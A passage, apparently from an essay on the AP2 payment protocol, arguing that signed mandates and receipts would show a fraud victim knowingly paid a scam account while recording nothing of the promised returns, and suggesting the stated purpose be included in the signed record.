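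A signature might even weaken her position afterwards. AP2's mandates and receipts are intended to serve as evidence in disputes about what the user saw. In her case they would prove that she knowingly sent the money to that account, but would contain nothing about the returns the fraudsters had promised. A payment system could include the stated reason in the signed record, which would at least preserve what she was told, but the bank would still be approving a payment whose purpose nobody had checked.
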